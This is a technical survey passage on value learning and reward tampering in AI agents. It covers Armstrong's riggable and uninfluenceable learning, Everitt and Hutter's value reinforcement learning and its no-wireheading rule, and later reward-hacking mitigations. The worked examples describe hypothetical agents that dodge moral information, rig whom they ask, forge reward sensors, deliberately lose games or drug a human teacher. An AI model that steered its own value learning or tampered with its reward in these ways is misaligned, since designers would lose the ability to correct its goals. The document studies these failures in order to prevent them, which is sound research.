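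Armstrong also shows that the conservation condition is not enough to stop an agent from avoiding moral information. Suppose the agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the moral option, and it can make either three of one or one of the other. It does not yet know which is easier to make, but it will find out before it acts, so it expects to make three of the easier option and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source is about to reveal that the harder option is the moral one, the agent would have to make one of that option and would score 1, so it avoids the source. The condition still holds, because the situation is symmetrical between cake and death and each keeps an expected probability of 0.5 whatever the agent does.

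Armstrong's repair is to require the same equation given any fact f:

E[later probability of U given f | a] = present probability of U given f

If f is "death is easy", asking the source would make the probability of death, given f, equal to 0. The stronger condition requires that probability to be 0 already, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding the source. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and suspected that it might be too strong to be useful.

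The weaker condition also permits some drastic actions. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* describes an agent that learns from people's answers and builds a robot to randomly rewire their brains to give one answer or the other. If the odds of each answer match the agent's present beliefs, its expected belief does not change.

Another of Armstrong's proposals does without a probability distribution over utility functions. The agent maximises a function u until its programmers tell it to switch to v, and its utility then becomes

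v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 1 from u if nothing changes and 3 from v after a switch. Its expected utility after the switch is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, the same as without the switch, so it has no reason to cause the switch or prevent it. But this agent would destroy anything it will value later for the smallest gain in what it values now. It may also have no reason to preserve the mechanism the programmers use to update it.

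### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) separates two properties that a good learning process should have. Its reward functions score complete histories, so they are utility functions in Dewey's sense. A learning process is any rule that assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after each complete history h, as P₂ does in Dewey's formula. The agent also has a prior over environments μ.

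The learning process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with,

Σ{h} P(h | past, π) Σ{R} P(R | h) · R

is the same for every policy π, at every point in the interaction. Otherwise it is riggable. This is the conservation condition applied to the average reward function instead of to each probability separately. The two versions agree unless some candidate is itself a mixture of the others.

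The learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed rule P(R | μ), linking environments to reward functions, such that

P(R | h) = Σ{μ} P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The environment was fixed before the agent acted, so the agent cannot expect to shift its beliefs about it. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable.

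The main example is a child who asks one parent what career to choose. The parent answers "banker" or "doctor", and the child adopts the corresponding reward function. Becoming a banker is easier and yields a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor yields only 1 under the doctor reward function. The learning rule stays the same, but its properties depend on the child's prior beliefs.

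| Prior belief | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, each career equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

Under the first prior, the child learns which career both parents favour, which is a fact about the world. Under the third prior, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career.

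Under the middle prior, no choice the child makes changes the odds, yet no rule P(R | μ) reproduces what the child learns. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of banking while this environment is still possible, so the rule must assign banking a probability of 1 there. A child who asks the father and hears "doctor" likewise becomes certain of medicine, so the rule must also assign medicine a probability of 1 in the same environment, which is a contradiction.

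Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested an analogy with medical trials. Unriggable learning is like a treatment that has no effect on average, though it may help half the patients and harm the other half. Uninfluenceable learning is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient.

A small change in an agent's abilities can make its learning riggable. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot runs an internet forum and earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter. It checks for this right by asking for a password. If the bot can only send this request, it learns whether each user already knows the password. If it can send any message, its best policy is to tell everyone the password and then admit them.

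### Reversing a goal without changing the odds

To show that unriggable learning can still go wrong, Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss determines its colour. On heads it plays white and its reward is 1 if white wins; on tails it plays black and its reward is 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours.

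The agent ends up with the "white wins" function with probability 1/2 whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because afterwards it earns its reward by losing, and losing a competitive game on purpose is much easier than winning one. The stronger condition from Armstrong's 2015 paper fails, however, because given that the coin will land heads, the agent ends up wanting white to win if it leaves the functions alone and black to win if it swaps them.

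Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse to the rule that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. For any unriggable process, there is another process, with its own set of environments and its own prior, such that

1. every action has the same probability of leading to each observation as before;
2. every complete history leads to the same average reward function as before;
3. the new process is uninfluenceable.

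The new set of environments can always be the set of all deterministic environments, in which each sequence of actions has a single fixed outcome. Armstrong (2018) had shown in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* that an agent cannot tell a random environment from a suitable mixture of deterministic ones over any finite number of turns.

For the child who thinks all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the new process uses the same four environments but different reward functions. If both parents would say "banker", the reward function is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function. If they would disagree, it is the average of the banker and doctor functions. A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" considers it equally likely that the father would say "banker" or "doctor", and the average of the reward functions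 in those two environments is the banker function.

An agent's value for a policy depends only on the average reward function, so the original process and its uninfluenceable equivalent have the same best policies. The theorem therefore applies to the chess player too, and some uninfluenceable learner also makes the swap and loses on purpose. Its reward functions are strange mixtures that no designer would have chosen. Uninfluenceability prevents manipulation only if P(R | μ) links environments to sensible reward functions.

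The post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a simpler equivalent, in which a ghost with an opinion about the child's career possesses whichever parent the child decides to ask. The child then learns a fact about the ghost, and every answer is as likely as before. The two situations differ once the child can get more information. If the child reads the mother's diary and now thinks there is an 80% chance that she will say "banker", while the father's chance remains 50%, the choice of parent changes the odds and the process becomes riggable. Reading the ghost's diary would change the odds for both parents equally. Learning that is unriggable but not uninfluenceable therefore depends on a coincidence in the agent's beliefs, which new evidence will usually remove.

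### What a riggable learner will give up

A riggable learner may accept a loss under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child scores 10 − 1 = 9 by asking the mother and becoming a banker, or 1 by asking the father and becoming a doctor. The child therefore asks the mother, even though asking the father is better by 10 to 9 under the banker function and by 1 to 0 under the doctor function.

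A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes an agent that can either give a person heroin or ask whether they want to try it. If it gives them the drug, it sees their ecstasy and adopts a utility function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person says no, and the agent adopts a function that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Asking is better under both functions, but the agent scores each action by the function it would adopt after taking it, so it compares 5 for giving with 1 for asking and gives them the drug.

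Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never sacrifices reward with certainty in this way. They also prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and preserves mixtures, so the learning rule keeps its structure. A particular riggable learner may therefore never make such a sacrifice with the reward functions it has, but the structure of its learning does not prevent one.

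### Learning from what would have happened

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by replacing what the agent will observe with what it would have observed under a fixed default policy. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope. The agent cannot affect a function written an hour ago, but if the person will write it an hour from now, the agent can write its own. If the instruction refers to what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again has no influence, because a note it puts in the envelope itself is not evidence of what the person would have written.

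Formally, let π₀ be the default policy. The new rule is

P(R | μ) = Σ{h} P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

The sum averages what the original process would have learned from each of the histories that π₀ would produce in environment μ. The result depends on μ but not on what the agent does.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld based on the child's choice. The father is one square from the start and the mother is two squares away on the other side. Money lies directly above the starting square and is worth 10 to a banker; a stethoscope lies directly below and is worth 1 to a doctor. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. Under the default policy, the agent walks to the mother, so the correct reward function is whatever she would say. The standard agent updates on the first answer it hears and stays at 50–50 if it asks nobody. The researchers trained both agents with Q-learning,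 a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. The table gives the rewards of the learned policies.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent's best policy | Reward it expects | True reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks mother, takes money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
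| All four pairs equally likely | Asks father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, career unknown | Asks father, follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but its rule requires the answer to appear in its history, so it wastes four turns getting the answer. In the second row, it knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids hearing the answer, because at 50–50 the money still counts for half of 10.

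The third row is weaker evidence for the counterfactual agent. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and it loses only because the experiment counts the mother's answer as correct. If the default policy had been to walk to the father, the standard agent's behaviour would have been right. The second row does not depend on the choice of default policy, since both parents give the same answer.

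### Causal diagrams of reward tampering

The same problem arises when the agent can reach the program that computes its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse it with causal influence diagrams. These have nodes for the agent's actions, its rewards and other variables, and arrows for causal influence. An agent can have an incentive to change a variable as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that variable, to a reward. Such a chain does not guarantee an incentive, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

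Their running example is a gridworld with rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks. The function becomes correct if the agent visits the user's square. The agent can also step on two other squares that switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

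One remedy is for the agent to judge future states by its current reward function. If it foresees how a new function would change its later behaviour, it protects the current one, as an observation-utility maximiser does. In the gridworld, this agent avoids the user and collects rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its current function will govern all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, and it ends up collecting diamonds. However, it does not prepare for corrections that it could have foreseen.

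Everitt and colleagues describe two uninfluenceable designs that do prepare for them. A direct learner treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's input as evidence about it. If it knows the user is reliable, it visits the user as soon as possible. A counterfactual learner works out what its reward function would have become under a safe default policy, such as walking to the user and staying there.

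In both diagrams, every chain from the learning data to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only reason to affect the data is then to make it more informative, about the intended function in one design and about the counterfactual one in the other. For the direct learner, this requires three assumptions:

1. The user's input affects the world only through the agent.
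2. The input carries no information about anything except the intended reward function.
3. The rewards do not depend directly on the input.

Even then, an agent seeking more informative data might interrogate the user by force. The result also does not cover the delusion box, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

Armstrong compared the two frameworks and found that they match closely. To the agent, the user's intended reward function is part of the unknown environment. In both frameworks, learning is uninfluenceable when the agent's beliefs about its reward function are beliefs about something it cannot change.

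The direct learner depends heavily on the likelihood, which is the probability of each possible user input given each possible reward function. The designers must specify it because the agent never observes the intended reward function and so cannot learn this relation from data. They commonly assume that users are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that users make mistakes but choose better options more often. That assumption does not describe input that the agent has tampered with. If the agent learns from corrupted input as though it came from a Boltzmann-rational user, it will draw the wrong conclusions. It may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

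The counterfactual learner does not need a likelihood, because it can learn from experience how the reward function changes. But that process must work the same way in the real and counterfactual worlds. The learner may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the default policy. To guard against such failures, Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent plans as though its current learning process will never change. It then has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process if it goes wrong.

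### Linking facts to a reward function

An uninfluenceable learner can still have a terrible goal, so the definition cannot guarantee safety by itself. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a learning process that always assigns probability 1 to a reward function counting the smiles of the agent's human teacher. Nothing the agent does can change this, so the process is uninfluenceable, yet the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The commenter concludes that this line of mathematics is probably a dead end unless researchers add constraints that treat the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment. But the example does not make the definition useless, because the definition is meant to stop an agent from steering its learning away from a good goal, and the smile-counting agent has the wrong goal from the start.

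The post makes a related point with an example of two guards, one of whom always lies. An agent wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. If it immediately asks one guard at random and adopts the answer, it counts as a proper learner, although it will adopt the wrong goal half the time. If it more carefully works out which guard is truthful before asking, its learning is riggable, because it can put off the question forever or force the truthful guard to give a convenient answer.

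Both examples arise because observable facts do not determine what anyone ought to maximise. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* calls the missing premises "bridging assumptions". For instance, an agent that sees someone order Sichuan hot pot needs such an assumption to infer their preferences. The order might show that they like spicy food or that they misread the menu, and the agent can be certain about every physical fact in the scene and still not know which.

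The designers also have to settle these rules early. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. Fixing the rules in advance avoids this, but the designers must then define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply, and any mistake becomes permanent.

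Researchers are still trying to find bridging assumptions that fit real people. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop the usual assumption that a person already acts almost optimally. They study an observer who tries to infer a person's reward by watching that person learn a task. They model the person either as a learner whose average regret shrinks towards zero or as one who gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that no guarantee is possible for others.

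Value reinforcement learning learns a utility function from the reward signal instead of from a person's behaviour. It limits the agent to actions that keep predicted rewards consistent with the agent's beliefs about utility, which is meant to prevent tampering.

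## Value reinforcement learning and its condition against wireheading

A reward signal is a convenient source of evidence for a value learner, because the designers only have to give high rewards when they like what they see. But a capable agent may be able to forge the signal. Everitt and Hutter designed value reinforcement learning (VRL) to keep this convenience while removing the incentive to forge rewards. Their agent determines which actions are forbidden by comparing two of its own predictions, so the designers don't have to list the ways to tamper with a sensor.

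### One action and one reward

In the model, the agent takes a single action a and receives a single reward. The action leads to a state s, which again consists of an inner state š and a delusion d, the condition of the reward sensor. A principal, who may be a person or a program, observes the state and issues the inner reward ř = u*(s), where u* is the true utility function. The inner reward is therefore the true reward. The agent sees only the observed reward

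r = d(ř)

For an intact sensor, d(ř) = ř. For a sensor that the agent has fixed at 1, d(ř) = 1 whatever ř is.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. B concerns what will happen. It consists of B(s | a), the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s), the probability of observing reward r in that state. Q, which Everitt and Hutter write as C, concerns what is valuable. It gives each candidate utility function u a prior weight Q(u). Each candidate implies one definite reward in each state, so Q implies reward probabilities too:

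Q(r | s) = Σ Q(u), over all u with u(s) = r

When the agent observes reward r in state s, it drops every candidate that implied a different reward and rescales the rest:

Q(u | s, r) = Q(u) / Q(r | s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise

This update treats every observed reward as if it came from an intact sensor, whereas B accounts for the sensor's condition. An agent that has set its sensor to always read 1 is certain to observe 1, so B(1 | s) = 1. But Q(1 | s) is still only the weight of the candidates that assign 1 to the state, and the rule against wireheading relies on this difference.

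The VRL value of an action is the utility the agent expects, judged by the beliefs it will hold after seeing the reward:

V(a) = Σ{s} B(s | a) Σ{r} B(r | s) Σ{u} Q(u | s, r) · u(s)

### Without the rule, VRL is reward maximisation

An agent that simply maximises V behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. The only candidates that keep any weight after reward r are those with u(s) = r. Their weighted average is therefore r:

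Σ{u} Q(u | s, r) · u(s) = r

Putting this into the formula for V gives

V(a) = Σ{s} B(s | a) Σ{r} B(r | s) · r

which is the expected observed reward. The proof divides by Q(r | s), so it requires that at least one candidate with positive weight implies each reward the agent might observe.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the result with a chess player that can bring about either a neutral position or a lost game, and can put its sensor into any condition it likes. It is considering two utility functions:

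| Candidate | Prior weight | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose with its sensor fixed at 1. The observed reward rules out u₁, which implies a reward of −1 for a lost game. This leaves u₂ with a weight of 1, so the agent is certain that u₂ is correct. The value of the action is therefore 1 × u₂(lost) = 1. A neutral position with an intact sensor is worth 0, because both candidates assign it 0, so the agent chooses to lose.

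Everitt and Hutter's further claim that the neutral position is worth 0 whatever the agent does to its sensor fails when the sensor is fixed at 1. The agent then observes a reward that neither candidate allows, and the update divides by zero. The conclusion still holds, since losing with a forged reward is worth 1 and the honest neutral position is worth 0.

### Consistency-preserving actions

The rule allows an action only if it is consistency-preserving. This means that for every state s the action might lead to, and for every reward r,

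B(r | s) = Q(r | s)

The condition allows an action only if the agent expects to observe each reward exactly as often as its beliefs about utility imply. The constrained VRL agent chooses the allowed action with the highest V.

Such actions satisfy the conservation condition, under which an agent's expected later belief about the utility function equals its present belief. For any candidate u and any state s that the action might lead to, the expected later belief is

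Σ{r} B(r | s) · Q(u | s, r) = Σ{r} Q(r | s) · Q(u | s, r) = Q(u)

The first step uses the rule. In the second step, Q(r | s) cancels the denominator in the update, which leaves Q(u) for the one reward that u implies and 0 for every other reward.

The no-wireheading theorem follows directly. In the formula for V, the sum over rewards can be replaced by Q(u), which gives

V(a) = Σ{s} B(s | a) Σ{u} Q(u) · u(s)

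Observed reward no longer appears in the formula for a permitted action's value. Such an action scores well only if it leads to states that are good according to the agent's current beliefs about utility, so the agent gains nothing by shifting those beliefs.

For permitted actions, however, V is still the expected observed reward, so the constrained agent is still a reward maximiser, but with fewer options. Only the rule protects against wireheading. If it wrongly permits an action, this agent has as much incentive to take that action as AIXI would.

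The proof of the theorem uses only Bayes' rule, so the evidence does not have to be a reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a person's utility function from the person's actions. In that setting, r would stand for the person's action, and each candidate u would give a probability for that action. An agent that planned to drug the person would predict different behaviour under B than under Q, and the rule would forbid the plan. Everitt and Hutter expect their construction to extend to such cases but did not work it out.

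### Which delusions pass the test

In the chess example, the rule can be checked for each action. The probabilities under B come from applying each delusion to the rewards that Q implies. For instance, a sensor that reverses the sign of the reward turns a 2/3 chance of −1 into a 2/3 chance of 1.

| Action | Chance of −1, 0, 1 under B | Chance of −1, 0, 1 under Q | Permitted? | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
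| Neutral, sensor intact | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Neutral, sensor fixed at 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Neutral, signs reversed | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Neutral, sensor fixed at 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | No | Undefined |
| Lose, sensor intact | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No | Undefined |
| Lose, signs reversed | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No | 1/3 |
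| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No | 1 |

Losing honestly has an expected value of (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1) = −1/3. The best permitted value is 0, so the agent chooses the neutral position, as it would under u₁.

Everitt and Hutter state that any action passes the test if it fixes the sensor at 0 or reverses the signs. By their own definition, this is true in the neutral position but false in the lost game. The error does not affect the theorem, but the test matters for sign reversal. Losing with the signs reversed has a value of 1/3, so the agent would choose it over the neutral position if the test allowed it.

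A sign reversal passes the condition in the lost game if the agent gives each candidate a weight of 1/2, because −1 and 1 are then equally likely with or without the reversal. The reversal has a value of 0, the same as losing without it, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. But nothing stops the agent from choosing it, and the agent would then always settle on the wrong candidate. If u₁ is true, a lost game produces an inner reward of −1, the sensor shows 1, and the agent becomes certain of u₂.

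Everitt and Hutter argue that agents will avoid such harmless-looking delusions because tampering takes effort and altering a signal can never make it more informative. The second reason is weak here because a sign reversal preserves all the information in the signal. The harm arises because Q uses the altered reading without correcting for the reversal.

### The rule in every state or on average

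Everitt and Hutter ask whether the rule could hold on average over the states an action might lead to, instead of in each state. For a single action, it is enough to average the reward probabilities. Suppose that for every r

Σ{s} B(s | a) · B(r | s) = Σ{s} B(s | a) · Q(r | s)

Then the expected observed reward still equals the expected utility under Q, so the theorem's formula for V holds as long as V is defined.

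Averaging the beliefs about utility instead is not enough. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, with the sensor fixed at 1 in both. The first candidate assigns 1 to the first state and 0 to the second, the second candidate does the opposite, and each has a weight of 1/2. A reading of 1 makes the agent certain of the first candidate in the first state and of the second candidate in the second state. The weights still average 1/2, so the action satisfies the conservation condition as Armstrong first stated it. But V is 1, while the expected utility under Q is 1/2.

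The VRL rule forbids this action because the rule applies to each state separately. In this respect, it resembles Armstrong's stronger condition, which requires the agent's expected belief to stay the same given any fact, including which state the action led to.

### Building beliefs that agree

The rule is useful only if it allows actions that leave the sensor intact. Everitt and Hutter therefore assume that B(r | s) = Q(r | s) in every state where the sensor is intact. They propose two ways to make this assumption hold.

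The first starts with B, which the designers take from an ordinary reinforcement learner that models its environment. They then find a few states in which the sensor is certainly intact, for example by running the agent under close supervision. Each such state gives one equation per possible reward:

B(r | s) = Σ Q(u), over all u with u(s) = r

The designers solve these equations for the unknown weights Q(u). In the chess example, an honest lost game is enough to determine both weights. If B gives a 2/3 chance of −1 and a 1/3 chance of 1, then u₁ must have a weight of 2/3 and u₂ a weight of 1/3. An honest neutral position doesn't determine the weights, because both candidates imply 0 and the equations require only that the weights add up to 1. With n candidates and k possible rewards, the designers need at least n/k honest states.

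The method works for a finite list of candidates, but the equations may have no exact solution. The designers can then choose the weights that fit best, though honest actions may fail an exact test as a result. Everitt and Hutter leave open how close the approximation must be and how to handle infinite lists.

The second construction starts with Q. The designers also specify B(r | s, ř), the probability of observing r in state s when the inner reward is ř, and define

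B(r | s) = Σ{u} Q(u) · B(r | s, u(s))

If designers correctly specify that an intact sensor shows the inner reward, B and Q automatically agree in honest states. But to do this they must know how every state affects the sensor, even if the agent represents states in a neural network that nobody can read. With that knowledge, they would not need the rule, because they could have the agent maximise expected inner reward. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider the first construction more feasible.

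The agent was tested in a toy model that uses both constructions. The model has 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions: intact, signs reversed, fixed at −3, or fixed at 3. Rewards are the seven whole numbers from −3 to 3. The 10 candidate utility functions are built from straight lines and sine waves, with more weight on the simpler ones. The agent can move directly to any state.

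The reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. The VRL agent first had to recover Q from B. With 10 candidates and seven rewards, it needed at least two honest states, and two well-chosen ones were enough to recover the weights to high precision. It then chose among the permitted actions, which under most parameter settings led only to states with an intact sensor. Reversed signs usually failed because the prior was not symmetrical.

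The experiment confirms that the algebra works and that the weights can be recovered. It is not evidence that a learned model of the world would agree with any Q. Everitt and Hutter built B from a prior over the same 10 functions and specified what each delusion does, which guaranteed that a suitable Q existed.

### Universal priors for both sets of beliefs

An agent closer to AIXI would use a universal prior over environments for B and a universal prior over computable utility functions for Q. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the two priors may be sufficiently consistent, but they list this as an open question.

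It may not work without further adjustment, for two reasons. Both priors weight hypotheses by program length, but a program that predicts rewards and one that computes a utility function can differ in length even when they imply the same rewards in every honest state. B and Q can then assign different probabilities to the same reward, but the rule requires them to be exactly equal. A universal prior over environments also loses some probability to programs that stop producing output, so its reward probabilities can add up to less than 1. In that case, they cannot all equal those of a Q whose weights add up to 1.

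One could allow a small discrepancy between B and Q. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and in each state the absolute differences between B(r | s) and Q(r | s) add up to at most ε. Then the expected observed reward of an action differs from its expected utility under Q by at most ε. An agent that picks the permitted action with the highest expected observed reward therefore loses at most 2ε of expected utility compared with the best permitted action. Rough agreement between B and Q would be enough for a single action, but nobody has shown that two universal priors agree even roughly in honest states.

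### Whether any action is permitted

Everitt and Hutter also assume that at least one action passes the test. This is a strong assumption because the rule covers every state that has a positive probability, however small. Suppose that when a house robot bakes a cake, there is a one-in-a-million chance that steam will jam its reward sensor at 1. B and Q differ in that state, so the rule forbids baking. A universal prior rules out very little, so every action might lead to some such state. The averaged version of the rule with a small tolerance would permit baking, since a one-in-a-million accident changes the averaged probabilities by at most one in a million.

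The agent can also end up without permitted actions when B learns something that Q cannot. Suppose the chess player reads in a rulebook that the referee gives −1 for a loss. B now predicts with certainty that an honest loss will give −1. But only rewards can change Q, so Q still assigns −1 a probability of 2/3. Losing honestly then fails the test, although nobody has touched the sensor. To prevent this, B and Q would have to learn from the same evidence.

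### Candidates that endorse delusion

The theorem removes the incentive to change the evidence, but the state s in its final formula still includes the condition of the sensor. A candidate based on observed reward therefore still assigns higher value to a state with a forged sensor. If every candidate is inner-state-based, their weighted average is too, so V depends only on the inner state.

The rule gives some protection even when the list includes candidates that assign high utility to delusion. A sensor fixed at 1 passes the test in a state only if every candidate with positive weight assigns 1 to that state. Suppose the list includes u₁, which counts a lost game as −1 whatever the sensor shows, and a candidate whose utility is the observed reward. As long as u₁ has any weight, the rule forbids the agent from losing with its sensor fixed at 1. But this protection requires an exact test.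 If the test allows small discrepancies and u₁ has a very small weight, the action passes.

A universal prior over all computable utility functions would include candidates that value observed reward. No reward is evidence against these candidates, so honest play cannot remove them.

### More than one action

If the agent acts only once, it does not need the rule. It could directly maximise

Σ{s} B(s | a) Σ{u} Q(u) · u(s)

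and it would have no incentive to change the evidence. The reason for defining V with later beliefs, and then restricting the actions, is that the agent is supposed to go on learning. If it used the same Q(u) at every step, it would never learn anything. If it used an updated Q at each step, its goal would keep changing, and it would have a reason to avoid learning so that its future self would keep its present goal. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, compare such an agent to someone who keeps making dentist's appointments and cancelling them at the last moment.

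A VRL agent avoids the conflict by judging outcomes according to what it will believe later. But the no-wireheading theorem covers only a single action, and its proof does not automatically extend to more than one, for two reasons.

A permitted action can destroy the agreement between B and Q that the theorem assumes. Suppose the chess-playing agent will play a long series of games and gives u₁ and u₂ equal weight. For a won game, u₁ assigns 1 and u₂ assigns −1. The agent permanently reverses the signs in its sensor and loses the first game, which the rule allows because both readings are equally likely. If u₁ is true, the sensor shows 1 and Q moves all its weight to u₂.

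B accounts for the reversal and predicts a reading of 1 for every further loss, and Q now predicts the same. The rule therefore still permits losing, which the agent considers the best possible result. The rule forbids repairing the sensor and then losing, because B would predict −1 and Q would predict 1. It also forbids winning with a repaired sensor. The agent had no incentive to reverse the signs, but once it has done so, the rule prevents it from correcting the mistake.

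The other reason is that the agent chooses its later actions after seeing its earlier rewards. The conservation condition fixes the average of the agent's later beliefs, which is all that matters when it takes one action. When it takes several, it also matters which belief it holds in which circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player that swaps its reward functions before a coin toss. Its learning is unriggable, so it meets the condition after every history, but the player still reverses its goal.

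### A later test for sequences of actions

The 2018 report comes closest to giving a multi-step version of the rule. Its agent has a reward predictor, which assigns each possible reward function a probability of being the true one and updates these probabilities on data from people. The agent also has separate beliefs about how the world will behave, including what data will arrive. The predictor corresponds roughly to Q and the beliefs about the world to B. A policy passes the "corruption test" if, for every possible reward function, the agent's expectation of the predictor's later probability equals the current probability.

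Everitt and Hutter prove a narrower result for this test than for the single action. They compare two policies that send different data to the predictor but produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, whatever the environment and the true reward function. If, given each possible sequence of later actions and observations, the predictor's expected later belief equals its current belief, the agent is indifferent between the two policies. The agent therefore has no "direct" incentive to corrupt data, meaning it does not do so merely because the data would mislead the predictor into giving high rewards.

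Indirect incentives remain. The agent may prefer a policy because of its actions and observations, and that policy may also happen to corrupt the data. The corruption becomes dangerous when it reinforces itself. In one of the report's examples, an action inserts a false record into the data that assigns the maximum reward to repeating the action. If a predictor treats the record as accurate, it will recommend the action again at the next step.

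The test can also fail every policy. Suppose the predictor is uncertain whether the user will ask for rocks or diamonds, but the agent already knows the user will ask for diamonds. Then the agent expects the predictor to assign more probability to diamonds under any policy, so no policy passes. The report suggests comparing the predictor's expected later belief with what it would be under some default policy, instead of with its current belief.

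If the agent used a single set of beliefs for both jobs, as in Dewey's argument, every policy would pass the test, making it unnecessary. But such an agent is hard to build, because full Bayesian reasoning often requires too much computation and designers prefer systems with separate components.

No published result appears to fully extend the original no-wireheading theorem to sequences of actions. The 2018 report was replaced by a 2019 paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues, and none of the main designs in that paper restricts the agent to policies that pass a test.

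### Screening what a trained agent learns

More recently, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies a related idea to neural networks. Before the agent learns from a new experience, the method simulates a stretch of training with and without it, then scores the two resulting policies using the agent's current estimate of future reward. If including the experience lowers the score, the method discards the experience. To save computing power, it runs this check only when the observed reward differs noticeably from what the agent's reward model predicted.

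In one of the gridworlds, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5. An ordinary learner triggers the bonus repeatedly and pushes the box down. The screened learner rejects the experiences that would teach it to do this and keeps moving the box up. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the screened agents finished with about the same true performance as agents trained on the true reward.

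The method restricts what the agent learns, while VRL restricts what the agent does, so the method is not a multi-step version of the VRL theorem. It is guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε, provided the agent's estimate is within ε of the true performance of both policies. In general, though, ε is not guaranteed to be small.

Both methods need something the designers can trust at the start. VRL needs honest states from which to recover Q, and Opryshko and colleagues' method needs initial data without reward hacking. Random behaviour was enough for their robot tasks, since it rarely triggered the false rewards, but for the gridworlds they had to build safe versions with the loophole removed. In one gridworld, where a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, they also supplied a model of the world that the bucket does not affect.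 This is similar to the knowledge about sensors that VRL's second construction requires.

### Corruption by accident

Everitt and Hutter's last assumption is that the sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. They use it to justify learning from observed rewards as though they were inner rewards. Under this assumption, if the rule removes the incentive to tamper, the observed reward always equals the inner reward and the agent learns correctly. They call the assumption very natural, since people who train reinforcement learners assume that the agent receives the reward they send.

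Everitt and colleagues' 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels gives several examples that violate it. In a boat-racing game, a trained agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets over and over. It scored highly without altering any sensor, but lost every race. In another example, a house robot's sensor short-circuits in the shower, which the robot did not plan.

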